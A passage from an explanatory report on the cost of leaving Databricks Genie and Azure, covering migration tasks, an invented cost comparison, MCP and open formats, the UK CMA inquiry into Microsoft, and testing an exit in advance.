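| SQL and Spark programs | Mostly keep | Translate commands specific to Databricks |
| Metric views | Recreate from the same text | Rewrite the formulas in the new platform's language |
| Pages | Copy the text and restore links | Keep the text, but rebuild its links and priority |
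| Learned snippets | Extract again | Replace with whatever the new platform can learn |
| Permissions | Grant again under the same system | Translate into a different system |
| Gateway policies | Recreate | Rewrite |
| Genie Agents | Recreate and test | Build new agents and test |

Permissions are the riskiest part because a mistake may not be obvious. If the small shop moved `sales` without its row filter, every query would still work, but the manager of the North region could see southern orders. After the move, the shop should run the same query from the manager's account and the owner's. The manager should get $65 and the owner $125.

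### What leaving might cost

An example with invented figures shows why the kind of move matters. The fitness company has 50 terabytes of data and pays $20,000 a month for its platform. Transferring data out costs $80 per terabyte, and staff time costs $600 a day.

| Cost | Databricks on AWS | Rival platform |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Staff time | 80 days: $48,000 | 330 days: $198,000 |
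| Running both platforms | 2 months: $40,000 | 4 months: $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$92,000** | **$282,000** |

Data transfer is a very small part of either total. Staff time is the largest part, as it was in Forrester's model.

The totals also show how far a supplier could raise its price before the customer had a financial reason to leave. If every platform costs $20,000 a month and the switching cost is spread over the company's three-year planning period, the move to AWS adds about $2,600 a month. It therefore pays off only if the price of Azure Databricks rises by more than 13%. The move to a rival platform adds about $7,800 a month and pays off only if the price rises by more than 39%.

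If Microsoft raised the price of virtual machines on Azure, a customer could move to AWS and keep using Databricks. If Databricks raised the price of DBUs on all three clouds, changing clouds would not help, and the customer would have to leave Databricks to avoid the increase, which is more expensive. The freedom to change clouds therefore protects customers from Microsoft much better than from Databricks.

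### The case that open formats and MCP keep customers free

Companies used to fear that a database supplier would store their data in a format only its own software could read. Delta Lake removes most of that risk. SQL is a widely used standard, and a company can keep its definitions as text outside any platform.

MCP makes it easier to change the assistant that employees use. If the fitness company replaces Copilot with Claude, Genie can answer the same questions from the same data through the same server. Microsoft IQ also supports MCP, so the company could connect an agent to both Genie and Microsoft IQ and compare their answers before dropping either.

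Even learned context may be cheaper to replace than it seems, because the company can take the text of its past queries with it when it leaves. In Sikaria's experiment, such queries were a very good source of definitions, and Patel and colleagues' agent wrote its own useful notes cheaply. If other software can repeat this on a company's own history, losing the snippets would be a temporary inconvenience.

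### The case that context and governance bind them

MCP standardises how an assistant calls a tool, so a company can connect a different assistant to Genie with little effort. MCP does not cover the information the tool holds, so a replacement for Genie would need the company's definition of "active users" and its rules on who may see the figure and which actions need approval.

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Hinchcliffe (2026), chief research officer at the analyst firm Frontier Research, distinguishes between access and portability in Microsoft IQ. A connector lets another agent reach a service, but to move its work elsewhere, a company would also have to take its source mappings, agent skills, policy decisions, tests and records of past actions, in good enough condition to keep working. He adds that Microsoft can offer customers a wide choice of models while its context, testing and operating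 tools become more valuable to keep. The same reasoning applies to Databricks, which also lets customers choose among models and stores the context itself.

This kind of dependence grows with use. In its first month, the fitness company has a few definitions that it could rewrite in a day. After three years, it may have hundreds of certified metrics, thousands of permissions and a set of agents whose weaknesses the staff know. An auditor may ask for the finance department's approval of a formula and for evidence that an agent handled last year's accounts correctly. Software can extract the formula from an old query, but it can't reproduce the approval or the evidence.

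On balance, open formats and MCP solve the older problem of getting data out and make it easy to change assistants or models. They do less to help customers move their permissions, policies and approved definitions, which the July agreement encourages them to invest in.

### The UK inquiry into Microsoft's business software

Customers also depend on Microsoft for the programs in which they read Genie's answers. In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) turned its attention to Microsoft's business software. Its earlier investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that Microsoft's licensing terms put AWS and Google at a disadvantage when customers wanted to run Microsoft software on their clouds. If the fitness company has to take other Microsoft software with it to AWS, the licences could add to the cost of leaving.

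The business software inquiry is relevant to Genie because Microsoft controls Teams, Excel and Copilot, and competes with Genie inside them. Microsoft could make Fabric IQ work as soon as an employee opens Copilot, while still requiring an administrator to install a package for Genie. The July instructions for Copilot Cowork were already more complicated than those for ChatGPT, but this could equally be because the product was unfinished or because Microsoft deliberately put Genie at a disadvantage. Rules that gave outside products equal access would help Snowflake as much as Databricks. Azure Databricks itself is not the subject of the inquiry.

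### Testing an exit before it is necessary

Hinchcliffe considers a working exit test better evidence of portability than support for MCP. The fitness company could run a small one by giving two engineers a week to rebuild one Genie Agent, with the ten tables it uses, on another platform. They would ask the rebuilt agent 30 questions with known answers and record how many answers still matched, whether each user saw only the permitted rows and how many hours each part of the work took.

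If a company tested a move to another supplier and found that transferring its tables took an hour but its permissions took three days, it would know that it depended on its current supplier more for permissions than for tables. It could then keep its metric formulas, permission rules and test questions in its own files and update them whenever staff changed the originals. It could also use the test results in its next contract negotiation, since a supplier has less room to raise prices for a customer that has already practiced leaving.
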